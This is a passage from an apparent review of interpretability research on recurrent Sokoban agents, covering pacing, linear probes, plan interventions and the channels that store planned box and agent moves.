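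They also point to the ResNet, which had the same amount of training and almost never paces. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training penalises loops far more heavily in a ResNet than in a DRC. A network without memory computes the same move probabilities whenever it returns to the same position, so it can easily get stuck in a loop until time runs out.

#### Do plans improve faster during a cycle?

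Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes to read the planned box moves from the network's activations, and scored them against the moves the agent later made. The score, F1, is 100 per cent when the probe finds every future move and predicts no false ones. On hard levels, the plan improved faster while the agent paced in cycles. F1 rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 points at matching times in levels without a cycle. The plan also grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

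But the plans were worse at the start of a cycle, with an average score of 51.1 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent at the comparison steps, which were matched to the cycles for time but not for plan quality. A worse plan has more room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, plans improved at almost the same rate, about 2.0 per cent per step during cycles and 1.9 per cent otherwise. The figures are good evidence that the agent paces when its plan is poor, but not that the network computes any faster during pacing.

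#### Making it cheaper to stand still

For a more direct test, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new DRC(3,3) agents that could stand still. The penalty for moving was 0.1 per step, as before, and the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. If pacing is a way of waiting, agents should wait in whichever way carries the smallest penalty. They did stand still more when the penalty for it was lower, while the total number of steps spent standing still or going round in cycles stayed roughly constant. The agents trained for 800 million steps and solved between 60 and 70 per cent of medium levels.

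This helps to distinguish loops used for waiting from loops caused by indecision. On a level with two equally good routes, FAR.AI's agent took three steps to the right, walked back to its starting point and then went left. An agent that loops only because it keeps switching between routes would have no particular reason to stand still when the penalty for doing so was reduced. Some cycles remained, which is consistent with Taufeeque and colleagues' view that a small fraction are accidental.

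Most of the cycles have been described as deliberate, but the evidence doesn't show that the network tracks whether it is waiting. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering yes. Training could have produced the cycles just by making harmless moves more likely whenever the plan was incomplete.

#### Why training would reward waiting

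Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyse agents that can choose between acting on the world and taking a "thought action", which changes only their internal state. They prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, because it could make the same eventual move sooner and avoid the discount. An imperfect policy can still benefit. If $v(s,\tau)$ is the expected reward from situation $s$ with internal state $\tau$, moving to internal state $\tau'$ is worthwhile when

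$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau') > q(s,\tau,a) \quad \text{for every ordinary action } a,$$

where $q(s,\tau,a)$ is the expected reward from taking $a$ now and following the current policy afterwards. The agent must already behave better in state $\tau'$ than in state $\tau$, by enough to make up for the delay.

One example is a corridor of ten squares with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two internal states, and at first it always walks left in one and right in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch to the better internal state before walking. After four rounds it switches only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it never switches.

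This resembles the fading benefit on medium levels, but it doesn't imply that pacing should eventually disappear. Unlike the agent in the corridor, which can store the best action for every square, a DRC can't store the best action for every Sokoban position, so some levels may always be worth a delay. The DRC also computes on every step, whether or not it is pacing, and has to move to get more steps. The design in *Looped Actor* (2026) lets the number of internal repetitions vary with the situation, so an agent that uses it could compute for longer without pacing.

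### Comparison with A* search

If the network were running a conventional search, we might expect it to need more thinking steps on levels where a search program has to examine more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the position with the lowest total of moves made and estimated moves remaining. They estimated the remaining moves by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. A* took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor.

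Taufeeque and colleagues compared the number of positions that A* expanded with the number of thinking steps that the network needed. They describe the two as uncorrelated in one place and as weakly correlated towards the end of the range in another, and conclude that the network and A* use different heuristics. That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the network searches. The effort A* needs depends heavily on its heuristic, so another search program with a better heuristic could also need more effort on different levels.

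The result counts against the idea that the network examines roughly the same positions as A*, in roughly the same order. This result and the link between thinking steps and solution length together fit a method that extends several paths at once, because such a method needs time in proportion to the length of the paths, however many alternative positions there are. But long solutions also give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so the link with length is only weak support.

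### What the behaviour leaves open

Extra steps let these networks continue a useful computation. Anokhin and colleagues have since shown the same thing by varying the architecture during training. They ran each layer only once per move and compared networks that kept their state between moves with networks that did not, using about the same computation per move. The networks that kept their state stopped improving in Sokoban at two to four layers. The others did worse at every computation budget, and at the largest budget they were still improving at sixteen layers.

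Many methods improve with repetition, including flood fill, value iteration and growing a path from both ends. A network would also improve if it used the extra time to recognise more complicated patterns on the current board, as if it had more layers. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* raised this possibility on LessWrong, and it is compatible with Anokhin and colleagues' finding that time can substitute for depth.

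Taufeeque and colleagues give two arguments against a related explanation, that extra steps merely let a heuristic use information from more of the board. Pool-and-inject already carries information across the whole board, and the ResNet covers more of the board in a single pass but plays worse. They consider this weak evidence. The first argument is especially limited because pool-and-inject can't carry the shape of a route. They conclude that the behaviour strongly suggests search but doesn't rule out a heuristic computed over several steps. The premature push also fits both accounts. A search might not yet have found the blocked corridor, or a path growing back from the far end of the corridor might not yet have reached the entrance.

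## Plans read out with linear probes

Success rates can't show whether the network had worked out a route before its first push, so Bush and colleagues used linear probes to look for such routes in the Cambridge agent's activations. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the activations, with weights trained to predict a chosen fact. A classifier this simple can't find a way around walls, so if it can predict where a box will go twenty moves from now, the network must already have done most of the computation needed for that prediction.

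### Two labels for every square

What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares next to it, so Bush and colleagues expected a plan to consist of notes attached to squares. They defined two labels:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

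Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. For example, suppose the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square down onto a target. The box's current square and the next one have the push label "right", the corner has "down" and the target has "never". After the box leaves its first square, that square's label changes to "never", unless another box will cross it later.

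The labels describe what the agent goes on to do, so the experimenters could fill them in only after each level had ended. They don't include when a push will happen or which box it will move, and if two boxes will cross the same square, the label records only the earlier push.

The agent label records the direction in which the agent arrives at a square, and the box label records the direction in which a box leaves it. The agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it, so both labels put the push on the same square. One-square probes were moderately worse at reading the agent's exit direction and slightly worse at reading the box's arrival direction.

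### How well the probes predict

The smallest probe, 1×1, predicts a square's label from the 32 cell-state values at that square. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible labels, and uses the same weights at every square. The 3×3 probe also uses the values at the eight surrounding squares, so it has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on activations after the third tick, taken from 3,000 episodes on the unfiltered training levels. They tested the probes on 1,000 episodes from other unfiltered levels.

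Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Judging by the published scores, about nine squares in ten have the push label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead. For one label, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds, and

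$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so each direction counts as much as "never". A probe that always predicts "never" would score about 19 per cent.

For comparison, baseline probes received the board itself in place of the network's activations. Averaging the published scores for the five labels gives these results, in per cent:

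| Probe input | Agent, 1×1 | Agent, 3×3 | Box, 1×1 | Box, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 80.2 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Layer 2 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Layer 3 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 93.9 |
| Board only | 22.6 | 46.2 | 25.4 | 52.3 |

The baseline is easy to beat because a 1×1 probe on the board receives only the contents of one square, such as a wall, a box or a target, and this is almost no help in predicting where a box is going. The baseline's low score shows that the network, not the probe, predicted the routes, but it doesn't show how the network predicted them.

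Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the plan square by square, at the position in its memory that matches the square on the board. If it spread the information about one square over a whole patch of its memory, a 3×3 probe would do far better than a 1×1 probe. The neighbouring squares add only 1 to 8 points when the probe reads the network, compared with 24 to 27 points when it reads the board. Probes covering 5×5 and 7×7 patches also gain little.

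This seems right, although the gain isn't negligible in every layer. For boxes in layer 3, the 3×3 probe cuts the gap to a perfect score from 12.6 points to 6.1. Some of the information may be stored one square away from the square it describes. Taufeeque and colleagues occasionally found such an offset in FAR.AI's agent, in features that mark targets. The neighbouring squares may also help simply because routes are continuous, so if an arrow points into a square, the route probably continues from there.

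Bush and colleagues also tested a rival idea, that the network stores a list of moves such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a layer's whole cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the 1×1 probe but did only a little better than probes that received the board. This rules out only a list that a linear probe can read. But the agent's map of directions is very easy to read, so a map describes its plan much better than a list does.

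### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues drew the 1×1 probe's predictions as arrows on the board after each tick or step. The arrows usually form routes connecting particular boxes to particular targets. Some arrows are wrong, but later steps correct nearly all of them. These mistakes are far more common in the agent's walks between pushes than in the box routes. The group suspects the network computes the box routes first and then fits the walks around them.

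In one level, a route grew forward from the bottom-right box until it joined a piece that had grown back from the top-right target. In another, between the first and fifth ticks, a route grew back from a target to a box. Sometimes two routes grew during the same tick. Bush and colleagues say this closely resembles parallel bidirectional search.

The network also revised routes. In one level, the arrows after the first tick led a box along the shortest route, down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced this one. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of them could reach only that target, and during the fourth and fifth ticks the other box's route changed to a different target.

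Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires. Some of the revisions could also come from simpler rules, such as a kernel that detects whether the agent has room to stand behind the box. The revision in the plugged corridor is harder to explain this way, because the problem depends on what lies further along.

In some tests, the experimenters changed the board while the agent was playing. In five levels, they put a wall across a planned route after the first step, and the network formed a new route each time. In another five, they removed a wall to open a shortcut. The network switched to the shortcut in three levels and kept the longer route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. That would be more consistent with a method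 that stops once it has joined boxes to targets than with one that keeps comparing route lengths.

The network formed routes for boxes even on boards with no agent. A search that simulates the game move by move would have no agent to move there, so this is evidence that the network plans a route for each box without tracking the agent. On some of these boards the routes later disappeared, and Bush and colleagues couldn't explain why.

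The bidirectional reading relies on chosen examples like these, from levels the group built by hand to make the plans easy to see. They show that routes can appear to grow from either end, but not how often this happens on ordinary levels. The drawings could also mislead because they show an arrow only where the probe scores a direction higher than "never". If the network strengthened a whole route at once, and the squares nearest the box started out slightly stronger, the arrows would still seem to spread outward from the box. The weights between neighbouring squares are better evidence of whether routes spread from square to square.

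#### Improvement over fifteen ticks

Bush and colleagues also measured how the plan changes before the agent's first move. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks, and scored the probes after each one. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in FAR.AI's agent, whose planned routes also became longer.

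The rising curve is good evidence that the network builds its plan gradually, but it doesn't show where the routes start. F1 measures how well the plan matches what the agent later did, so a bad plan that the agent carried out exactly would score 100 per cent. The curve therefore shows the plan getting closer to the agent's later actions. The extra levels that agents solve after thinking show that the plans also get better.

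A test with corridors comes closer to measuring growth from one end. Bush and colleagues built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, using the trap described earlier, in which pushing the first box onto the target at the entrance blocks the way to a second box and target at the far end.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
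| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Each extra thinking step therefore lets the agent handle about four more squares of corridor. We would expect this if a route had to grow back from the far end before it could affect the first push. The rate is well below the limit of nine squares per step, although the measurement is rough because it uses whole steps and a 50 per cent threshold. In five of the longest levels, the probes showed the agent's walking route growing back from the far box. When the route reached the target at the entrance, the plan for the first push changed, and the agent pushed the box aside instead.

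### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe may predict the agent's moves from information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues changed it while the agent was playing. For each label value $k$, the 1×1 probe has a vector $w_k$ of 32 weights. Adding this vector to the cell state $g_{x,y}$ at a square,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k,$$

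makes the probe more likely to read that value there. If the network reads its plan in the same way, the agent should change course.

The group built two kinds of level, 25 of each, and rotated and mirrored them to make 200 of each. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short route or a long one. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short route or a long one. The agent normally takes the short route.

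At every step, the experimenters added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added one direction vector to make the agent start on the long route. In Agent-Shortcut levels, they added it to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped there. In Box-Shortcut levels, they added it to the box's starting square until the agent pushed the box away. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of about the same size.

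| Layer changed | Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | Box-Shortcut, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in several of these tests, though their success varied widely. For Agent-Shortcut levels in layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 38 points. Disturbing every square of the short path may be enough to keep the agent off it, whichever vectors are used. The Box-Shortcut result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

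The experimenters marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. In the examples shown, the probe read out a changed plan along the long route after four steps. This suggests that the vectors affect how the network builds the plan, as well as its choice of the next move.

When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, success fell much further for walking paths than for box routes. A direction vector alone can often redirect a box, but redirecting the agent seems to depend more on closing off the path it would otherwise take.

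Interventions can also make the agent play better. Adding vectors for the right first moves let it immediately solve some of the 200 corridor-trap levels that it always fails without thinking steps. This is useful evidence because damage to the network would be unlikely to help it solve a level.

Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. For each version, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without. Versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from thinking, a correlation they call strong. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training and an agent's future moves are hard to predict while it still plays aimlessly.

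### Probes on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on FAR.AI's agent but used the hard Boxoban levels, where greedy play fails. Their probes received 192 numbers per square, made up of the hidden and cell states of all three layers. They excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan was still forming. Bush and colleagues used simple toy levels for their interventions and drawings of plans but ordinary unfiltered levels for their probe scores, so the contrast Taufeeque and colleagues draw with their use of toy levels doesn't apply to the probe scores.

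The box-direction probe had an F1 of 86.4 per cent. It predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened, although this figure doesn't account for false predictions.

To test whether the network uses the information, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raises the probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$. For a probe with weights $p$, this is

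$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

They also set the outputs for the competing directions to zero. The causal effect is the share of cases in which the agent's action then changed to match.

| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
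| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box-direction probe is the only one with a strong effect. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent tended to resist a new direction that would get a box stuck, for instance against a wall that the box would later have to leave. To allow for this, the best-case score counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing such a deadlock.

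The average of 49.3 per cent is a better guide to how well this probe controls the agent than the score of 82.5 per cent, which is no higher than three independent attempts would give. If each direction worked independently 49.3 per cent of the time, at least one of the three would work in $1 - 0.507^3$, or 87 per cent, of cases. The rule against deadlocks lowers the observed score somewhat. If the safe directions nearly always worked and the dangerous ones nearly always failed, we would expect a higher score, unless many boxes had no safe alternative.

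Taufeeque and colleagues offer another reason for the failures. They changed the plan only at the square where the box currently stood, so the rest of the old route was still in the network and contradicted the change. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan. In a later paper, they changed individual channels directly and got higher causal scores.

#### Why a good probe can fail to steer

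The agent-direction probe predicts fairly well, but changing the activations it uses barely affects the agent. A probe is trained only to predict the label, whether or not the network uses the information it finds. Suppose one channel controls the agent's moves and a second holds a copy of the same information that no later computation uses. A probe can predict equally well from either channel. If it uses the second, changing that channel will have no effect on the agent.

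In Sokoban, the planned pushes largely determine where the agent walks, because it has to get behind each box. Activations that encode the box routes could therefore predict much of the walk even if the network had no separate plan for walking. This fits Taufeeque and colleagues' view that the agent follows box directions first and uses walking directions as secondary guidance. But in a simple level with two equally good paths, where box directions couldn't determine the choice, intervening with the agent-direction probe made the agent commit to either path.

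The 7.1 per cent is hard to compare with Bush and colleagues' 98.8 per cent for walking paths because the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues closed off a whole path at every step, in levels that offered a ready alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in hard levels, where most alternatives are probably bad. The agents also differ, and the labels may differ too. Taufeeque and colleagues describe theirs as the direction in which the agent leaves a square.

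Probes for value have the same problem. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe on a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variance in the network's estimate of future reward. A probe that used only each channel's average over the board did almost as well, so the whole-layer probe was probably just counting the squares on the planned path, which nearly determine the remaining reward. Its accuracy therefore does not show that the network stores a value for each candidate plan and compares them. Probes on single squares did worse, and the group saw no sign that they picked out the values of different plans. The group also saw the plan for a box change from one route to another, but found no evidence that the network held several complete plans at once and chose between them.

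### Rediscovery by AI research agents

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used the Cambridge study as a test for automated research. They gave teams of six AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans, but withheld the original findings and cut off web access. The teams worked in an environment called Station, where AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another.

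Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 items: four on probing, four on how plans form and three on interventions. Over three runs, the teams recovered 8.33 items on average, or 75.8 per cent. They did best on probing but did not recover the finding that the network plans from both ends. Other automated research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent.

An AI model did the grading, and an author of the original study agreed with it on 64 of 66 sample judgements. The test isn't fully independent of the original work, since Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. The models may also have learned about the 2025 study in training, but the other systems used the same models and recovered very little, so memory alone can't easily explain the result.

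The successful runs give some support to the probing results, because the teams had to choose for themselves what to look for. The teams did not report bidirectional planning, but this is only weak evidence against it, because Du and Chung say that they struggled to get from probing to deeper explanations of the mechanism, and a team that never tracked where routes begin to grow could miss it.

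## The channels that store planned moves

The probes showed that a planned route is easy to read from the agent's activations, but they didn't show which parts of the network hold it. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the channels of FAR.AI's agent one at a time in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, posted in June 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. The agent's hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of the three layers. Many hold planned moves directly, so a person can see the plan without training a probe.

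There was some reason to expect single channels to be meaningful, because the gates of a ConvLSTM multiply activations channel by channel. This makes each channel a separate unit in the network's computation, unlike an arbitrary weighted mixture of channels, such as a probe might pick out.

### A route on two channels

A path channel for boxes belongs to one direction. High activation at a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it off in that direction. Suppose a box has to go down twice and then right twice to reach its target. In idealised form, the board and the two channels look like this, with B for the box and T for the target:

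```
board        down channel     right channel
B . .           1 0 0             0 0 0
. . .           1 0 0             0 0 0
. . T           0 0 0             1 1 0
```

The drawing leaves out the surrounding floor, where the agent stands to push. The route starts at the box. The box's square and the one below it are active in the down channel. The corner square is active in the right channel, so the route turns right there, towards the target. The target's square is inactive in both channels, so the route ends there.

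These channels store the same information as Bush and colleagues' push labels, with a separate map for each direction. Neither records the order of the moves, so the network can follow the route only because each push brings the box to the square that stores the next move.

A planned move has to be erased once the agent has made it, or a second box that later reached the same square might follow it. After a push, the agent stands on the square that the box has just left. At the first tick of the next step, the encoder sends the path channels a signal at that square, with the opposite sign to the planned move stored there, which cancels it. The plan therefore gets shorter from its start as the box advances.

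### Sorting the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by hand. They had also tried several established interpretability methods, including pruning, automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features. None of these worked well on this network.

| Group | Channels | What activity at a square means |
|---|---|---|
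| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave the square in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave the square in one particular direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Planned moves, with several directions mixed together |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly a target, sometimes also a box or the agent |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked where the agent stands |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked across the whole sheet |
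| No label | 21 | Nothing clear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Of the 20 box-movement channels, three are for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The rules of Sokoban treat all four directions alike, so the uneven numbers are probably an accident of training. Nine of the box-movement channels are in the bottom layer, seven in the middle and four at the top. All eight next-action channels are in the top layer, which the readout uses.

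Having several channels for one direction is useful because each layer update can move information by only one square. Copies in different layers let a route advance several squares within a single step. Some of the copies also store moves for different periods of the future.

The drawing above simplifies the real channels. According to the published notes, five of the eleven box-movement channels in the upper two layers mark a planned move with a strongly negative number. A negative activation therefore blocks a path only in a channel that marks planned moves with positive numbers.

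Most channels are also offset from the board. To correct this, Taufeeque and colleagues shifted the board's features by up to two squares in each direction, giving 25 possible positions, and kept the shift that best predicted each channel. In their table, only 25 of the 96 channels line up exactly. Nearly all the others are one square too high, one square too far left, or both. The encoder may cause part of this, because a 4×4 kernel has no central square and so must extend further on one side than the other.

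The group inspected every channel and judged all the fitted shifts correct, although their informal notes give a different shift for a few channels. Interpreting the weights requires correcting for the shifts, because a kernel that copies a value straight across between two misaligned channels moves it by one square on the board, and a kernel that appears to move a value may leave it in place.

### Removing the stored plan

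If the path channels carry the plan from move to move, the agent should perform worse when their stored state is removed. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium levels by removing the state that a chosen group of channels had carried over from earlier steps.

| Channels that lost their carried-over state | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
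| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection makes this a much better test, since the path channels might otherwise seem more important simply because there are more of them. With equal numbers, removing the state of path channels does about four times as much damage as removing the state of other channels.

The percentages are probably shares of the original solve rate, since the same paper describes a network that solves nothing as having dropped by 100 per cent. The agent normally solves 76.6 per cent of medium levels. If so, it would still solve about 32 per cent of them if every path channel lost its carried-over state, and about 69 per cent if only the other channels lost theirs.

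The remaining 32 per cent could come from levels where nine layer updates are enough to work out the next move from scratch, or from parts of the plan stored in the other 37 channels. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The ResNet solves 59.4 per cent of medium levels with no memory between moves, but it learned to play that way, while FAR.AI's agent learned to rely on what it had already computed.

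Removing a channel's carried-over state doesn't measure its total importance. A channel that marks the targets can lose all of that state and recover at once, because the targets are in the next observation. One entity channel, which combines boxes, targets and the agent, belongs to the group whose carried-over state hardly mattered, yet the notes describe it as very important because ablating it affected 18 of 20 levels. The path channels differ because they hold information that the network can't get directly from the board and needs time to compute.

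### Rewriting the stored plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed path channels during play to see whether the agent would move accordingly. They compared the results with those from their earlier probes.

| What the experimenters changed | Effect on box moves | Effect on agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 53.2% |
| Activations found by probes, best case | 82.5% ± 2.5 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

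The probe figures are the best-case scores from Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier study, where any of three directions could count as a success. For boxes, the channels score less than four points higher and the margins of error overlap, so this is hardly an improvement. If the group counted the channel scores in the same way, as a fair comparison requires, 86.3 per cent also overstates how often the agent would follow one particular change.

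The channels have a clear advantage over the agent-direction probe for the agent's own moves. This fits the earlier suspicion that the probe was reading information that predicts the agent's walk without controlling it. The labelled channels are part of the computation that produces the next move, so changing them should have more effect.

Even so, nearly half the attempts to redirect the agent failed. One plausible reason is that the network keeps copying the box plan into the agent-movement channels. If the experimenters change the agent's route but not the box routes, those channels still receive the old instructions.

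### Moves for now and moves for later

One channel per direction isn't enough when routes cross. Suppose the agent plans to push one box right across a square and, twenty moves later, push another box down through the same square. The channels have to store both moves for that square, and the agent has to make the rightward one first.

The network has separate short-term and long-term channels for planned moves. The short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and the long-term channels cover roughly the forty after that. By the published labels, seven of the twenty box-movement channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction, but only one of the ten agent-movement channels is long-term.

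The evidence for the split comes from measuring how well each channel predicts moves at different distances in the future. Taufeeque and colleagues used AUC, which for a given direction is the probability that a square where the move will happen has a stronger activation than a square where it won't. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The short-term channels score well up to about ten steps ahead, and the long-term channels score well beyond that, up to the end of the level. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues add that the long-term channels are poor predictors of moves that are about to happen. We would expect this if a long-term channel can show "down" on a square that a box will first leave to the right.

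Most squares on a board have no planned push, so a channel with a high AUC could rank nearly all the true squares near the top and still be active on several wrong ones.

#### Releasing the later move

In the example, the short-term right channel and the long-term down channel are both active at the crossing. The short-term down channel has to stay inactive until the first box has gone through. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, but the long-term channels are exempt, so they can store the later move without disturbing the earlier one.

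Taufeeque and colleagues traced this through the gates of one short-term down channel, L1H17. The name means hidden-state channel 17 in layer 1, which is the middle layer because they count layers from 0. They averaged the inputs to the channel's gates over squares where a box goes right first and down later.

Before the push to the right, the long-term down channel already sends L1H17 a signal through the output gate $o$. But the short-term right channel sends a large negative input to the gate $j$, which controls how much new content enters the cell. Leaving out the old cell state, which matters little in this network, the hidden state is roughly

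$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(i \odot j).$$

When $j$ is close to 0, $h$ is also close to 0, whatever the long-term channel contributes to $o$. Once the box has moved right, the short-term right channel becomes inactive at that square and $j$ rises. The stored move then passes into L1H17, and another short-term down channel in the layer below also contributes. The down instruction is now active, so the next box to arrive will move down.

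If the long-term channels transfer their moves in this way, their activity at the square should fall after the first push. Taufeeque and colleagues saw it fall for down, left and right, but not for up, and they don't explain the exception. The network has only one long-term channel for pushing up, so that channel might also serve another purpose, or the network might transfer those moves differently.

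The two periods give the plan a rough order, with short-term moves before long-term ones. This partly solves the problem that a map of directions can't show which of two boxes should go first when their paths cross. The scheme doesn't order two moves that are both far in the future, such as when a long-term down channel and a long-term right channel are active at the same square. The agent may not need this order until one of the moves is close.

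### From the box plan to the next move

The agent may be on the other side of the board from a box, so the boxes' routes don't directly give the agent's next move. The network has to convert each push into the position the agent must push from, connect those positions to the agent's current position, and then extract a single direction.

For the first part, the network only has to copy the box-down channel L1H17 into an agent-down channel, L1H18, one square further up, where the agent has to stand for the push. L1H17 marks planned pushes with negative numbers and L1H18 marks the agent's moves with positive ones, so the copy has to flip the sign. Negative kernels into $j$ turn the negative signal positive, which opens that gate, while positive kernels into $i$ and $o$ keep both negative. The new content $i \odot j$ is then negative, and multiplying it by a negative $o$ makes the result positive.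 A few weights of the opposite sign at the lower corners of the kernel also help select one route when several run side by side.

These copies cover the pushes but not the walking between them. The agent-movement channels fill these gaps by extending their own routes, which stop at the agent and at the boxes. Together, the copies and routes form a connected chain of instructions from the agent's square to a box, then along behind the box to its target.

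The network uses the four grid-next-action channels to select the move in this chain that applies now. At the first tick of a step, another top-layer channel marks the agent's square and raises the forget gate $f$ at that square in all four channels. Planned moves in any one direction then send a negative signal to the channels for the other three. If the plan is for the agent to move down, only the down channel remains strongly active at its square by the second tick. Taufeeque and colleagues found the forget gate to be important only here, because the signal builds up in the cell.

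Other gates in these channels subtract box moves from agent moves, which helps separate the agent's own steps from pushes further along. The only long-term agent channel is active on squares where the agent will move right in the distant future, and it suppresses those squares in the next-action channel for right.

Clearing the distant moves matters because pool-and-inject sends a channel's maximum to every square at the next tick. This maximum can indicate a direction but not the shape of a route. If a move planned for ten steps later were still active, the maximum would indicate its direction as well.

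By the last tick, one of the four pooled-next-action channels is active across its whole spatial grid. The readout then adds up the evidence and picks the move. Although the readout has 819,200 weights, it apparently does little further computation.

To check this account, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the grid and pooled channels to make the agent take a randomly chosen action at arbitrary steps. They report that both groups of channels controlled the next move very accurately. In their earlier study, they had found four channels in the top layer that encode the next move at the last tick.

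The grid channels settle on a direction at the second tick, and pooling broadcasts it at the third. A better plan that emerges only during the third tick may therefore come too late to change the current move. The agent would need another step to act on it, which could do harm if the current move is a push it can't undo.

### Where the labels run out

The labels fit some channels much better than others. To measure this, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 simple features. Five describe the current board: the agent, floor, empty targets, and boxes on and off targets. The other twelve describe future box moves, future agent moves and the next action, each with one feature per direction. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over each group of channels.

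| Group | Current board only | Future moves added |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| Agent movement, including next action | 13.3% | 50.8% |
| Combined plan | 23.4% | 48.0% |
| Entity | 70.7% | 76.7% |
| No label | 15.5% | 40.2% |

The paper's text says that the board features alone gave correlations below 20 per cent for every channel, but its figures contradict this, most obviously for the entity channels. The box-movement channels still follow future moves much more closely than they follow anything visible on the board, so the main conclusion holds.

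A correlation of 66.4 per cent corresponds to a little under half of the variation in a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as a lower bound, with good reason. The features are yes-or-no facts about what the agent later did, while the activations grow gradually and may also represent a route that the network then drops. The features also don't distinguish near moves from distant ones, so a short-term channel scores badly for staying inactive on distant moves. These reasons could explain a low correlation even if the labels are right, but they don't show that the rest of the variation also represents the plan.

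The fit also varies widely within a group. Individual box-movement channels range from 36 to 86 per cent. One unlabelled channel reaches 68 per cent, above the average for box movement, while another reaches only 9. Adding future moves improves the prediction of the unlabelled channels about as much as it does for the combined-plan group. Some of these 21 channels probably carry parts of the plan that nobody has managed to describe.

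Taufeeque and colleagues call the unlabelled channels "not very useful", which may be too dismissive, at least for harder levels. Performance on medium levels drops by 10.5 per cent when the group of 37 channels that contains them loses its carried-over state. The test doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the unlabelled channels, because the entity and next-action channels lost their state too.

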